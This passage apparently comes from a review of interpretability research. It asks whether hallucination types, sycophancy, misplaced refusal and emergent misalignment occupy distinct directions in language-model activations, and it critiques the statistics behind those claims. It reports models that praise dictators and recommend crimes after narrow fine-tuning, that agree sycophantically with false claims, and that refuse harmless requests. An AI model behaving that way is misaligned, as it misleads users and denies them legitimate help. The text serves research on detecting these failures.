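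### Only coverage gaps stood out in GPT-2

Korun then tried to induce each type in GPT-2, with 15 prompts per type. The weak-context prompts were fragments such as "The" and "It is". The ambiguous prompts included "She picked up the bat and", and the coverage-gap prompts included "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds. Korun recorded the fixed embedding of each generated token in one set of runs, and the final-layer activation that produced each token in another.

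| Average vector length | Weak context | Ambiguous | Coverage gap | Runs with a significant gap (against weak context, against ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed embeddings | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.22 | 13 and 18 of 20 |
| Final-layer activations | 245.8 | 243.6 | 237.3 | 4 and 3 of 20 |

Coverage gaps had the longest embeddings but the shortest activations. According to Korun, the embeddings are longer because technical prompts lead to rarer words, which have longer embeddings. Korun suggests that the shorter activations reflect lower confidence. But the prompts also contain rare or invented words, which could shorten the activations even without any failure.

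Angle measures, such as cosine similarity to the nearest cluster centre, didn't reliably separate any of the types. Weak-context and ambiguous prompts differed significantly in at most 3 of 20 runs on any measure. Korun had predicted that weak-context activations would be short, but they were the longest of the three types. Korun had also predicted that coverage gaps would have low similarity to every cluster. The only consistent signal was neither of these.

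Korun also set thresholds that assigned each token to one of the types or to none. The assigned type matched the intended one for 29.5% of tokens with embeddings and 18.5% with activations. Assigning the same labels at random would have matched 27.9% and 17.5%, so the thresholds hardly distinguished the types.

These results may also be weak evidence about hallucination, because no continuation of "The" is clearly right or wrong, and a model can't choose a wrong meaning for an ambiguous prompt. In one published example, GPT-2 continued "The bank announced record levels of" with "deposits", which is a sensible reading.

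### Sixty tokens aren't sixty examples

With 15 prompts of 60 tokens, each type has 900 activations. Treating them as 900 independent examples is a mistake called pseudoreplication, because tokens from the same continuation share a topic and style. If any two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts with $m$ tokens each are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

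independent examples. With a correlation of 0.2, the 900 tokens are worth about 70. A test that counts all 900 would then report a significant difference 58% of the time when there is none, instead of the intended 5%.

Korun tested the same activations at the token level and at the prompt level, where each prompt's tokens were averaged first. Token-level tests were significant 4 to 16 times as often, depending on the measure and the pair of hallucination types. In the most extreme case, the cosine with the nearest cluster centre seemed to distinguish ambiguous prompts from coverage gaps in 80% of runs at the token level but only 5% at the prompt level. These ratios are rough because there were only 20 runs, so 5% is a single run.

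Averaging by prompt leaves too few examples to detect a moderate effect. The difference in activation length between coverage gaps and weak context corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. With 15 prompts per type, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of 0.11. Korun suggests detecting the difference in 80% of runs would take at least 30 prompts per type, but the standard deviation formula given earlier implies about 67.

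All 20 runs used the same 45 prompts, so agreement between runs shows that the result doesn't depend on which tokens GPT-2 happened to sample. With so few prompts, others of the same kind could still give a different result.

### What whitening recovered

The results may be weak because GPT-2's activations are nearly all alike. Most have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the nearest cluster centre, so the differences between types are tiny. Korun (2026) tried to magnify these differences in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* by whitening the activations, which gives their main axes of variation equal variance.

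Whitening rescales the components it keeps so that they all have equal variance. The 16 largest components carry 98% of the variance in the original activations, but only 6% (16 ÷ 256) after whitening with 256 components kept. A difference between types that was hidden in small components can therefore affect angles and clusters, but so can noise in those components. A linear probe with unlimited data would gain nothing from whitening, because it can already rescale the components through its weights.

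Korun computed the whitening from 40 ordinary prompts and doubled the number of test prompts to 30 per type. After whitening, the most useful measure was the cosine with the nearest of 40 cluster centres, which hadn't reliably separated any of the types before. It averaged 0.180 for ambiguous prompts, 0.172 for weak context and 0.168 for coverage gaps, the order Korun had predicted. The difference between ambiguous prompts and coverage gaps corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66 and was significant in 8 of 20 runs after correction for multiple tests. Ambiguous prompts and weak context differed significantly in 3 runs, and weak context and coverage gaps in 1. This separation depends on direction, since whitening almost eliminated the difference in length.

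The larger set of prompts also exposed a false result. With the original 15 prompts per type, the strongest signal after whitening had been an entropy measure of how evenly an activation's similarities are spread over the 40 clusters. It distinguished coverage gaps from weak context in 13 of 20 runs after correction. With 30 prompts per type, it did so in 1 of 20, and Korun reclassified the signal as an artefact of the original prompts. Within the 16 largest components, the same measure had separated coverage gaps from ambiguous prompts in all 20 runs.

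Other results in the paper could be artefacts of the same kind. Korun describes a separation in the 256 smallest components as genuine, and it was significant in 16 of 20 runs. But that analysis used only the original 15 prompts per type, so the result hasn't been put through the check that the entropy signal failed. The conclusion that no group of components separates weak context from ambiguity could also be wrong, because a test with 15 prompts per type could easily miss a moderate difference.

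Korun suggests that GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is too small to distinguish these two types, and that larger models might be able to. All the tests for hallucination types used this one model, and the tests on activations covered only its final layer.

### Errors with and without knowledge

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and found a clearer separation. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, they asked a Llama and a Mistral model to complete 12,293 factual statements. They call a false answer an associated hallucination if the model gives it because the subject and the answer often appear together, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. An unassociated hallucination is an arbitrary answer, such as a made-up birthplace for someone the model knows nothing about.

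To tell the two types apart, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This cutoff divides a continuous quantity into two types, and many correct answers would also fall on the unassociated side.

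At layer 25 of the Llama model, the final-token activations of unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 among associated errors and among correct answers. In a t-SNE plot, the unassociated errors formed a separate group, while associated errors overlapped with correct answers. Two cluster scores also showed greater separation for the unassociated errors. Activations at the name were up to 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers. Korun also found shorter vectors for coverage gaps, but the comparison here includes correct answers.

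The next table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in the Llama model.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final-token activation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which are external to the model, detect unassociated errors almost as well as its activations do. In the least-viewed group of subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors. Much of the signal in the activations could therefore reflect how obscure the subject is, regardless of whether the answer is wrong, as with Simhi and colleagues' ignorance classifiers.

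The overlap between associated errors and correct answers also appeared when Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. The model then refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. This was similar to the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously answered correctly.

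### Does a good classifier mean there are clusters?

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, used a different definition and found a similar overlap. They asked a model each question ten times. They called an error overconfident if the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, and unaware if no answer appeared more than four times. They excluded cases in between.

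When four models had to choose between their own wrong answer and the right one, they chose their own 73% to 86% of the time for overconfident errors, but only 47% to 51% of the time for unaware errors, which is close to chance. In a three-dimensional plot of a Llama model's activations, unaware errors were visibly separate, but overconfident errors had no clear boundary with correct answers.

The main evidence for separable types comes from a trained classifier, a small neural network that reads the final-layer activation. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.91 across eight models and two question sets. But Zhang and colleagues trained it to distinguish confident answers from uncertain ones, regardless of whether the answers were correct. It therefore detects confidence and needs a separate fact-checker to identify errors.

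A classifier can also do this well when there are no clusters. Suppose confidence follows a single bell curve across questions, and a classifier measures it with random noise that has the same standard deviation as confidence itself. If a researcher splits the questions at the median into confident and uncertain halves, the classifier's AUROC is 0.83. If the researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters, the AUROC rises to 0.95, even though confidence across the full set of questions still has no gap.

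Zhang and colleagues' classifier likewise improved as they left out more of the middle. They do give another reason to suspect two groups: repetition counts of 6 to 8 were less common than counts of 10 or of 1 to 5. However, the count can't exceed 10, so questions that the model answers with quite different levels of confidence can often get the same count of 10. A model that gives its most common answer 95% of the time will repeat it in all ten attempts 60% of the time, and one that gives it 99.9% of the time will almost always do so.

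Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, distinguish confused hallucinations from stubborn ones by how activations change between layers. In confused hallucinations the model's internal reasoning is unstable, while in stubborn ones the layers settle on an answer too early. They combine these measurements with output probabilities in a non-linear classifier, which outperformed other detectors based on a model's internal states. Because the classifier's task is to separate true from false, its success shows that the measurements help detect falsehoods, but the two types could still be parts of one continuous range.

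A confident error may differ from a known fact mainly in how it responds to small changes, and its activations could still lie among those of correct answers. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) reports that stubborn errors resemble known facts in confidence, but that the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) curves about 2.5 times as sharply around them.

Clustering without labels is a more direct test. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) applied k-means to activations from right and wrong answers. It used the number of clusters that brought each cluster's error rate closest to 0% or 100%. This favours finding a separation, yet the clusters showed no obvious pattern. The result is only weak evidence against clusters, because the study pooled activations from many layers and its plot mostly reflected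 how activations change from layer to layer.

Even the choice of layer can differ between the two approaches. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) looked for the layer where the averages of truthful and hallucinated answers were furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. In several cases this was a very early layer, where the two groups still overlapped heavily and the gap between their averages reflected wording. A probe trained on labels can work well at a middle layer even if the groups are not well separated there.

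Clustering the differences in activations between failures and successes is better suited to the question of directions. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) did this in models that describe images, using pairs of truthful and hallucinated inputs for the same image. Subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what is specific to the image. But k-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the differences vary smoothly, so the groups alone don't show that there are distinct kinds of hallucination.

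### Two pathways, or one threshold?

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, sort answers by where a truth probe gets its information. They trained linear probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question. They called an answer question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't, since the answer alone then seemed to provide enough evidence. Both groups contain right and wrong answers, so they are types of truth signal and only indirectly types of hallucination.

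Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to be about better-known subjects. A classifier trained on the original activations predicted which group an answer belonged to with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models for which Luo and colleagues give detailed results. They conclude that the models' internal states contain information about which pathway is in use.

Both groups could instead come from a single signal with a threshold. Suppose that without the question, the probe tends to label every answer incorrect. Only the answers it originally labeled correct would then change label, so "question-anchored" would mean "originally labeled correct". These answers would be correct more often than the others, and a classifier could predict the group from the same activations the probe used.

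A second experiment has the same problem. Luo and colleagues took correct answers and replaced the subject of each question, which changed the probe's verdict more often for question-anchored cases. If the probe had already judged an answer wrong, changing the question so that the answer no longer fits should not change that verdict. Comparing the groups among answers with the same original verdict would test whether this explains the difference.

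They also measured how strongly the question influenced the probe's training loss and found two peaks, one near zero. This suggests two groups more directly, because it doesn't depend on whether the verdict changed. But the measure uses the gradient of the loss, which approaches zero whenever the probe is confidently right, so the lower peak may contain easy cases as well as cases where the question didn't matter.

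Better evidence comes from training a separate probe for each group and weighting the probes' outputs by the predicted group. In two models and four datasets, this raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 over a combination of two ordinary probes. The best direction for detecting errors therefore seems to differ somewhat between the groups. It could still change gradually between them, since two specialised probes can also approximate a gradual change better than one general probe.

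### Errors like those of people with aphasia

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, report three clusters of errors, but not in activation space. They compared the mistakes of LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, with those of 88 people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. They added random noise to LLaVA's weights, one layer at a time, and had it name pictures about 37 million times in total. A separate classifier sorted the responses into eight categories, including correct names, related words (such as "dog" for a cat), similar-sounding words (such as "mat" for "cat"), and invented words.

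For each response, Yang and colleagues calculated six "spectral" measures of the shape of the model's output distribution over its vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. These include how flat the distribution is and how many tokens share most of the probability. Flatness averaged 0.27 for correct names, 0.39 for related words, 0.59 for unrelated words and 0.83 for invented words unlike the target. The categories therefore differ on average, mostly along a scale from confident to uncertain.

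Yang and colleagues group the category averages into clusters for correct responses, meaning-related errors, and degraded outputs. The distances between the averages don't support this grouping well. Correct names and related words are only 1.27 apart but in different clusters, while unrelated words and invented words are 3.20 apart but in the same one. The paper also describes the categories as regions of a smooth curve, with errors changing gradually as damage to the model increases.

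That description fits the data better than three clusters do. The errors could still have different directions inside the model, because very different activations can produce equally flat output probabilities.

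## Do sycophancy, misplaced refusal and broader misalignment share a direction?

The evidence so far doesn't support a single direction for sycophancy, misplaced refusal and broader misalignment, and researchers disagree even about whether each has a single direction of its own. These are failures of behavior rather than knowledge, since a model that can answer correctly may still flatter the user, decline a harmless request or give reckless advice. Two such failures can have similar directions in one study and nearly perpendicular ones in another, sometimes in the same model. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the training data and in the texts researchers compare.

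### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

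Other researchers produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, computed a difference-of-means direction for misaligned behaviour in several of these models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that most cosines between the directions were above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found similar agreement among the medical, financial and sports versions of one Qwen model. It removed a common component, then calculated an index of the extent to which fine-tuning had moved the versions' activations in the same direction. The index was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for versions with random changes to the weights.

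In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues derived a vector for evil from instructions instead of bad training data. They compared a model's activations when a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) told it to be evil with its activations when the prompt told it to be kind. Narrow fine-tuning moved models along the resulting vector. The team also found separate vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists four more, for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

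Li and colleagues suspected that the misalignment directions were similar because the datasets were similar. The medical, financial and sports data all consist of requests for advice, whereas insecure code looks quite different. So they rewrote some datasets in another format while keeping the content. For example, a question about the model's favourite music became a request to write a function that returns its favourite music. The table gives the cosine similarity, averaged over layers, between directions from models trained on different data.

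| Base model | Training data compared | Format | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Same | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | Different | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | Different | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Same | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Different | 0.46 |
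| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | Different | −0.12 |

The Qwen rows nearly form a crossed design. The cosine was 0.80 when only the content changed and 0.46 when only the format changed, so format seems to matter more than content. Comparing the two code versions would complete the design. If format is the main factor, their directions should also be similar.

Noise could explain part of the drop. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average, so the researchers probably had fewer clearly misaligned answers for estimating a direction. Split-half cosines would show how much noise contributes. But an intervention also provides evidence against a single shared direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it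 to 1.3%.

An unpublished draft on a forum goes further and argues that there are at least three independent directions. It compares six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Different people trained two of them on bad medical advice, and the directions from these two had a cosine of 0.85, which serves as a check on reproducibility. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.75, and the directions from training on profanity and on malicious answers had a cosine of 0.41. But the medical direction had cosines of −0.24 and −0.08 with those last two. The author also used well-behaved fine-tuned models as controls, and concludes that harmful advice, encouragement of risk and a hostile persona are separate mechanisms.

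Directions that share a common core can still have a negative cosine, as the earlier example of (1, 3) and (1, −3) showed, so the draft is wrong to reason that a common core would make every cosine positive. Its clustering also implies a typical cosine below about 0.2 between the medical directions and the financial and sports ones, whereas the other studies found close agreement. The draft uses a different base model and a different method. It subtracts activations on neutral prompts from those on harmful prompts, and takes the vectors from slightly different layers. A direction computed this way may largely describe how each model processes a harmful prompt, whether or not the model then behaves badly.

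The label "misaligned" may also cover several kinds of failure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. Incidental features of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the speed with which a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment depended largely on the length of the responses.

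### Two kinds of refusal

A model may refuse because a request is harmful or because it doesn't know the answer. Aaliyan's 2026 workshop paper, *Two Refusals or One?*, compared the directions for these two behaviours at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 and reached at most 0.183. At the layer with the strongest safety direction, it was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B. Weakening the Llama model's safety refusals left its refusals for lack of knowledge largely intact. Aaliyan concludes that the two behaviours don't depend on the same main direction.

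Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using more closely matched prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. Each set has a question the model can't answer, a question it shouldn't answer and, as a control for each, a similar question it should answer. For example, the first might ask for a fictional person's phone number and the second for a real person's. Across six models, the peak cosine between the two refusal directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79.

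The cosine for Gemma-2-9B is 0.12 in one study and 0.71 in Son and colleagues' study. Son and colleagues report the value from the layer where the cosine is highest, which exaggerates it, but it stayed high in later layers. They found the same pattern in two newer models and with a second set of matched prompts. So the difference between the studies probably comes mostly from the prompts.

If Aaliyan's prompts for the two behaviours differed in topic and wording, those differences could have hidden a common refusal direction that matching then revealed. But matching may also have created some of the similarity. Son and colleagues' topics include fraud, cybersecurity abuse and access to personal data, so a model might decline to look up a fictional person's number partly for privacy reasons. Adding unanswerable questions on harmless topics, such as a fictional novelist's birthday, would help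 distinguish these explanations.

Some of their further evidence adds nothing to the cosine. Son and colleagues split each unit-length direction into a part along the average of the two and a part perpendicular to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. For a cosine of $c$, these lengths are always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}},$$

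so even perpendicular directions would have a common part of 0.71.

Probe transfer gives independent but uneven support for a shared direction. Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the common component. However, they measured accuracy rather than AUROC, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of the gap.

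### Misplaced refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as translating a sentence about a dangerous chemical. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared the directions for these misplaced refusals and for justified ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41 at layer 17. They argue that justified refusals share one direction across tasks, while the direction of misplaced refusals depends on the task.

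A cosine of 0.41 is weak evidence of overlap, because both directions were computed by subtracting the same average for answered prompts. The evidence that misplaced refusals span more directions is also ambiguous. Maskey and colleagues found that it takes more principal components to explain 80% of the variance among misplaced refusals than among justified ones. But the misplaced refusals came from tasks as different as translation, sentiment analysis and code-breaking, and differences between the tasks add variance whether or not the refusals differ. At layer 12, the tasks formed fairly distinct clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.45. Within tasks, the silhouette score for refused against answered prompts never exceeded 0.17.

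Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal, including misplaced refusals, requests beyond a model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. They describe the directions as geometrically distinct. In a Gemma model, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were near zero. However, each direction was estimated from 32 refusal prompts and 32 benign ones, and most of the directions drew their benign prompts from the same pool. If they shared the same 32 benign prompts, noise alone would give an expected cosine of 0.5.

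The cosines did place safety refusals in one group and refusals over missing abilities or information in another. This grouping could partly reflect the source of the prompts, since every category in the second group comes from one dataset. The effect of adding the directions is more informative. Adding any of the 11 made the models refuse more, with nearly the same balance between justified and misplaced refusals. The choice of direction mainly affected how a model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

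### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* has a better design than most comparisons because it independently varies whether the user's claim is correct and whether the response includes praise, within each of nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5. If the model repeats this but answers correctly when nobody suggests a wrong answer, it shows sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6, repeating it is genuine agreement. Either response can also include sycophantic praise, such as telling the user that they are brilliant.

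In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement at every layer. The two agreement directions were almost identical in early layers and nearly perpendicular by layer 25. In later layers, removing the subspace for one behaviour left the other two detectable. The paper concludes that the three behaviours are separate.

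Sycophantic and genuine agreement could still share an agreement direction. Both repeat the user's claim, and they differ in whether the claim is true. Suppose agreeing adds a vector $A$ to the activation and disagreeing subtracts it, while a true answer adds $T$ and a false one subtracts it. Sycophantic agreement then averages $A-T$ and genuine agreement $A+T$. The study computes each direction by comparing one behaviour with everything else. If all four combinations are equally common, the two directions are proportional to $A-T$ and $A+T$. With $A$ and $T$ perpendicular, their cosine is

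$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert^2-\lVert T\rVert^2}{\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert T\rVert^2}.$$

$T$ is about 7% as long as $A$ when the cosine is 0.99, and about 93% as long when it is 0.07. The divergence could therefore occur because the model gradually computes whether the answer is true, while the direction for agreement stays the same. Removing $A+T$ would then also leave $A-T$ nearly untouched at layer 25, as the study found. To test this, one could compute the shift from disagreement to agreement separately for true and false answers. If the two shifts are parallel, the model has one agreement direction and a truth direction.

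Steering experiments indicate that the behaviours are at least partly separable, though less cleanly than the main test suggests. In that test, changing one behaviour barely affected the others, but there was little room to detect a link between sycophantic and genuine agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones, so steering towards sycophantic agreement couldn't increase genuine agreement, and steering away from genuine agreement couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement much. A test on questions that invite misconceptions had more room, since the model initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. There, steering for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9.

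The result for praise doesn't depend on this floor and ceiling. But the researchers inserted the praise themselves, independently of agreement, so their data can't show whether a tendency to please leads a model to both praise and agree. A study could test this by measuring activations before the model replies and then recording whether it praises, agrees or does both.

In July 2026, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* further divided sycophantic agreement into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In its conversations, a user pushes back after a model has corrected a false claim or declined to take sides on an opinion. The cosine between the directions for the two kinds was 0.84 in a Gemma model and −0.11 in a Llama model. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the other had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91 in Gemma, but only 0.70 and 0.61 in Llama. But a probe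 trained on both kinds reached 0.92 on each in Llama, the same as or slightly better than probes trained on only one kind.

### Comparisons between the three failures

Researchers have mostly compared variants of one failure, and have less often compared sycophancy, refusal and misalignment with each other. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares a vector for a compliant persona with the refusal direction and treats them as structurally distinct. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary falsehoods barely detected sycophantic lying.

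Two directions with a low cosine can still affect the same behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a peacekeeper had cosines below 0.17 in absolute value with a direction computed for sycophancy. Yet steering with some of these roles changed sycophancy about as well as steering with the sycophancy direction. Less than 3% of a role vector's squared length lies along that direction, but the paper notes that a small component can have a large effect.

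Similarity between persona vectors can also come from the way researchers elicit them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) breaks persona vectors down into features learned by a separate network. A feature for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten closest to both the evil vector and the hallucination vector. A model told to act out a trait may write theatrically whatever the trait is, so the two vectors could share a role-play component unrelated to either failure.

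### Common cause, common recipe or common contrast set?

Two directions may be similar because a model uses the same internal representation to produce both failures, because both models went through the same kind of fine-tuning, or because researchers computed both directions from the same prompts and answers. These explanations predict different results when researchers change one factor at a time.

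| Change | Common cause | Common training recipe | Common contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a badly trained model with one trained on harmless data in the same way | Low similarity | High similarity | High similarity |
| Compare two badly trained models with different data formats and training methods | High similarity | Low similarity | High similarity |
| Use different prompts and answers to compute each direction | High similarity | High similarity | Low similarity |

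The most informative experiment would combine these changes. Each model trained on bad data would have a harmless control trained with the same data format and settings. The insecure-code model already has such a control, trained on insecure code requested for a security course. Researchers would subtract the control's activations from the model's, using different prompts for each pair, and compare the resulting directions across formats. If their cosine similarity were near the split-half ceiling, it would be hard to attribute to the training recipe or the contrast set.

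Existing studies control for only some of this. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model separately on medical, financial and sports advice, then looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to misalignment. Three of the top five heads, out of 368 candidates, were the same in all three models, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But they computed all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. The original model might yield a similar direction when given those answers. Computing the direction in that model, before it was trained on bad advice, would show how much of the similarity comes from the texts.

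*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* controls the texts more carefully by having one model read identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The resulting persona subspaces for four subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces from contrasts between writing styles overlapped even more, by 0.80, so a large overlap between subjects isn't specific to bad behaviour. However, the persona and style subspaces were largely distinct from each other, with an overlap of 0.18.

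The same study shows why it matters to compare against a model trained on harmless data. Training on bad data from four subjects raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128 nats (natural-log units), but training on harmless data of the same size and variety raised it by 115. Judges found 26.9% of the first model's own answers misaligned, compared with 1.0% of the second's. Most of the change in log-probability therefore came from fine-tuning of any kind. The baseline for the similarity index of 0.90 was a random change to the weights, which doesn't control for this effect.

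## Does the answer change with model, size and depth?

The similarity between two kinds of error can change a great deal from layer to layer, and further training can change it too. There is much less evidence about the effect of model size. Differences between models, such as the one between Gemma and Llama on the two kinds of sycophantic agreement, may be real, but noise or the choice of layer could also produce them.

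### Comparing two models

We can't use cosine similarity to compare directions in different models, because the order of the numbers in an activation is arbitrary. Suppose we swap the first and third numbers of every activation in model A and rearrange the weights to match. The resulting model B produces exactly the same outputs, but the cosine similarity between a direction in A and the matching direction in B can be below 1.

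| Direction | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Arithmetic | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sycophancy | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The recall directions in A and B have a cosine of 0, although the models are equivalent. Recall in A even has a cosine of 1 with sycophancy in B. The cosines within each model are more useful:

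| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Recall and sycophancy | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic and sycophancy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B now match, and C differs from both. A table of transfer scores would work the same way, and neither kind of table requires the models to have the same number of dimensions. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that take both images and text, with 3,584, 3,840 and 4,096 dimensions. It tabulated the cosines between colour directions within each model and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between the tables.

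Tables for failure types are much smaller than those for colours, since five types make ten pairs and a hundred shades make 4,950. To test whether two tables agree by chance, a researcher can shuffle the type labels in one of them, but three types have only six orderings, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the cosines. Cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one model correlate perfectly with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in another, although the types' directions are nearly separate in the first model and mostly shared in the second.

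The method for finding directions can also create a difference between models. Savietto and colleagues tried to make their models report a different colour by replacing one colour direction with another. Directions from average activations worked in 85% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model, while those from probes worked in 61% of attempts in one model and 4% in the other two. A researcher who used only probes might conclude that those two models lack usable colour directions.

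### Truth directions change with depth

Layers of the same model are easier to compare, since they all add to the same residual stream. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe on the last token's activation at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models read true and false statements from nine tasks. The table covers six of those tasks in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 32 layers.

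| Task | Example | Layers where a truth direction emerges | Variance along that direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | Early | 17.0% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany, from a list of five | Late | 1.1% |
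| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late | 1.0% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late | 0.5% |

Whether a probe transfers can depend on the layer, even when it works almost perfectly on its own task. By layer 4, the probe for single facts separated true from false statements almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10 it ranked negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and it ranked them correctly only from the middle layers onwards.

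Poulis and colleagues explain this with the two vectors from Bürger and colleagues' formula, $t_G$ for truth in general and $t_P$ for the part that reverses when a statement is negated. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. The shares were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, and $t_G$ had the larger share by layer 16. If the vectors are perpendicular and these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the shifts for affirmative and negated statements would have a cosine of about −0.6 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12 and above 0 by layer 16. Tests of the same statements in the same model could therefore find opposite shifts, separate directions or a partly shared direction, depending on the layer.

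### Why one fixed layer can mislead

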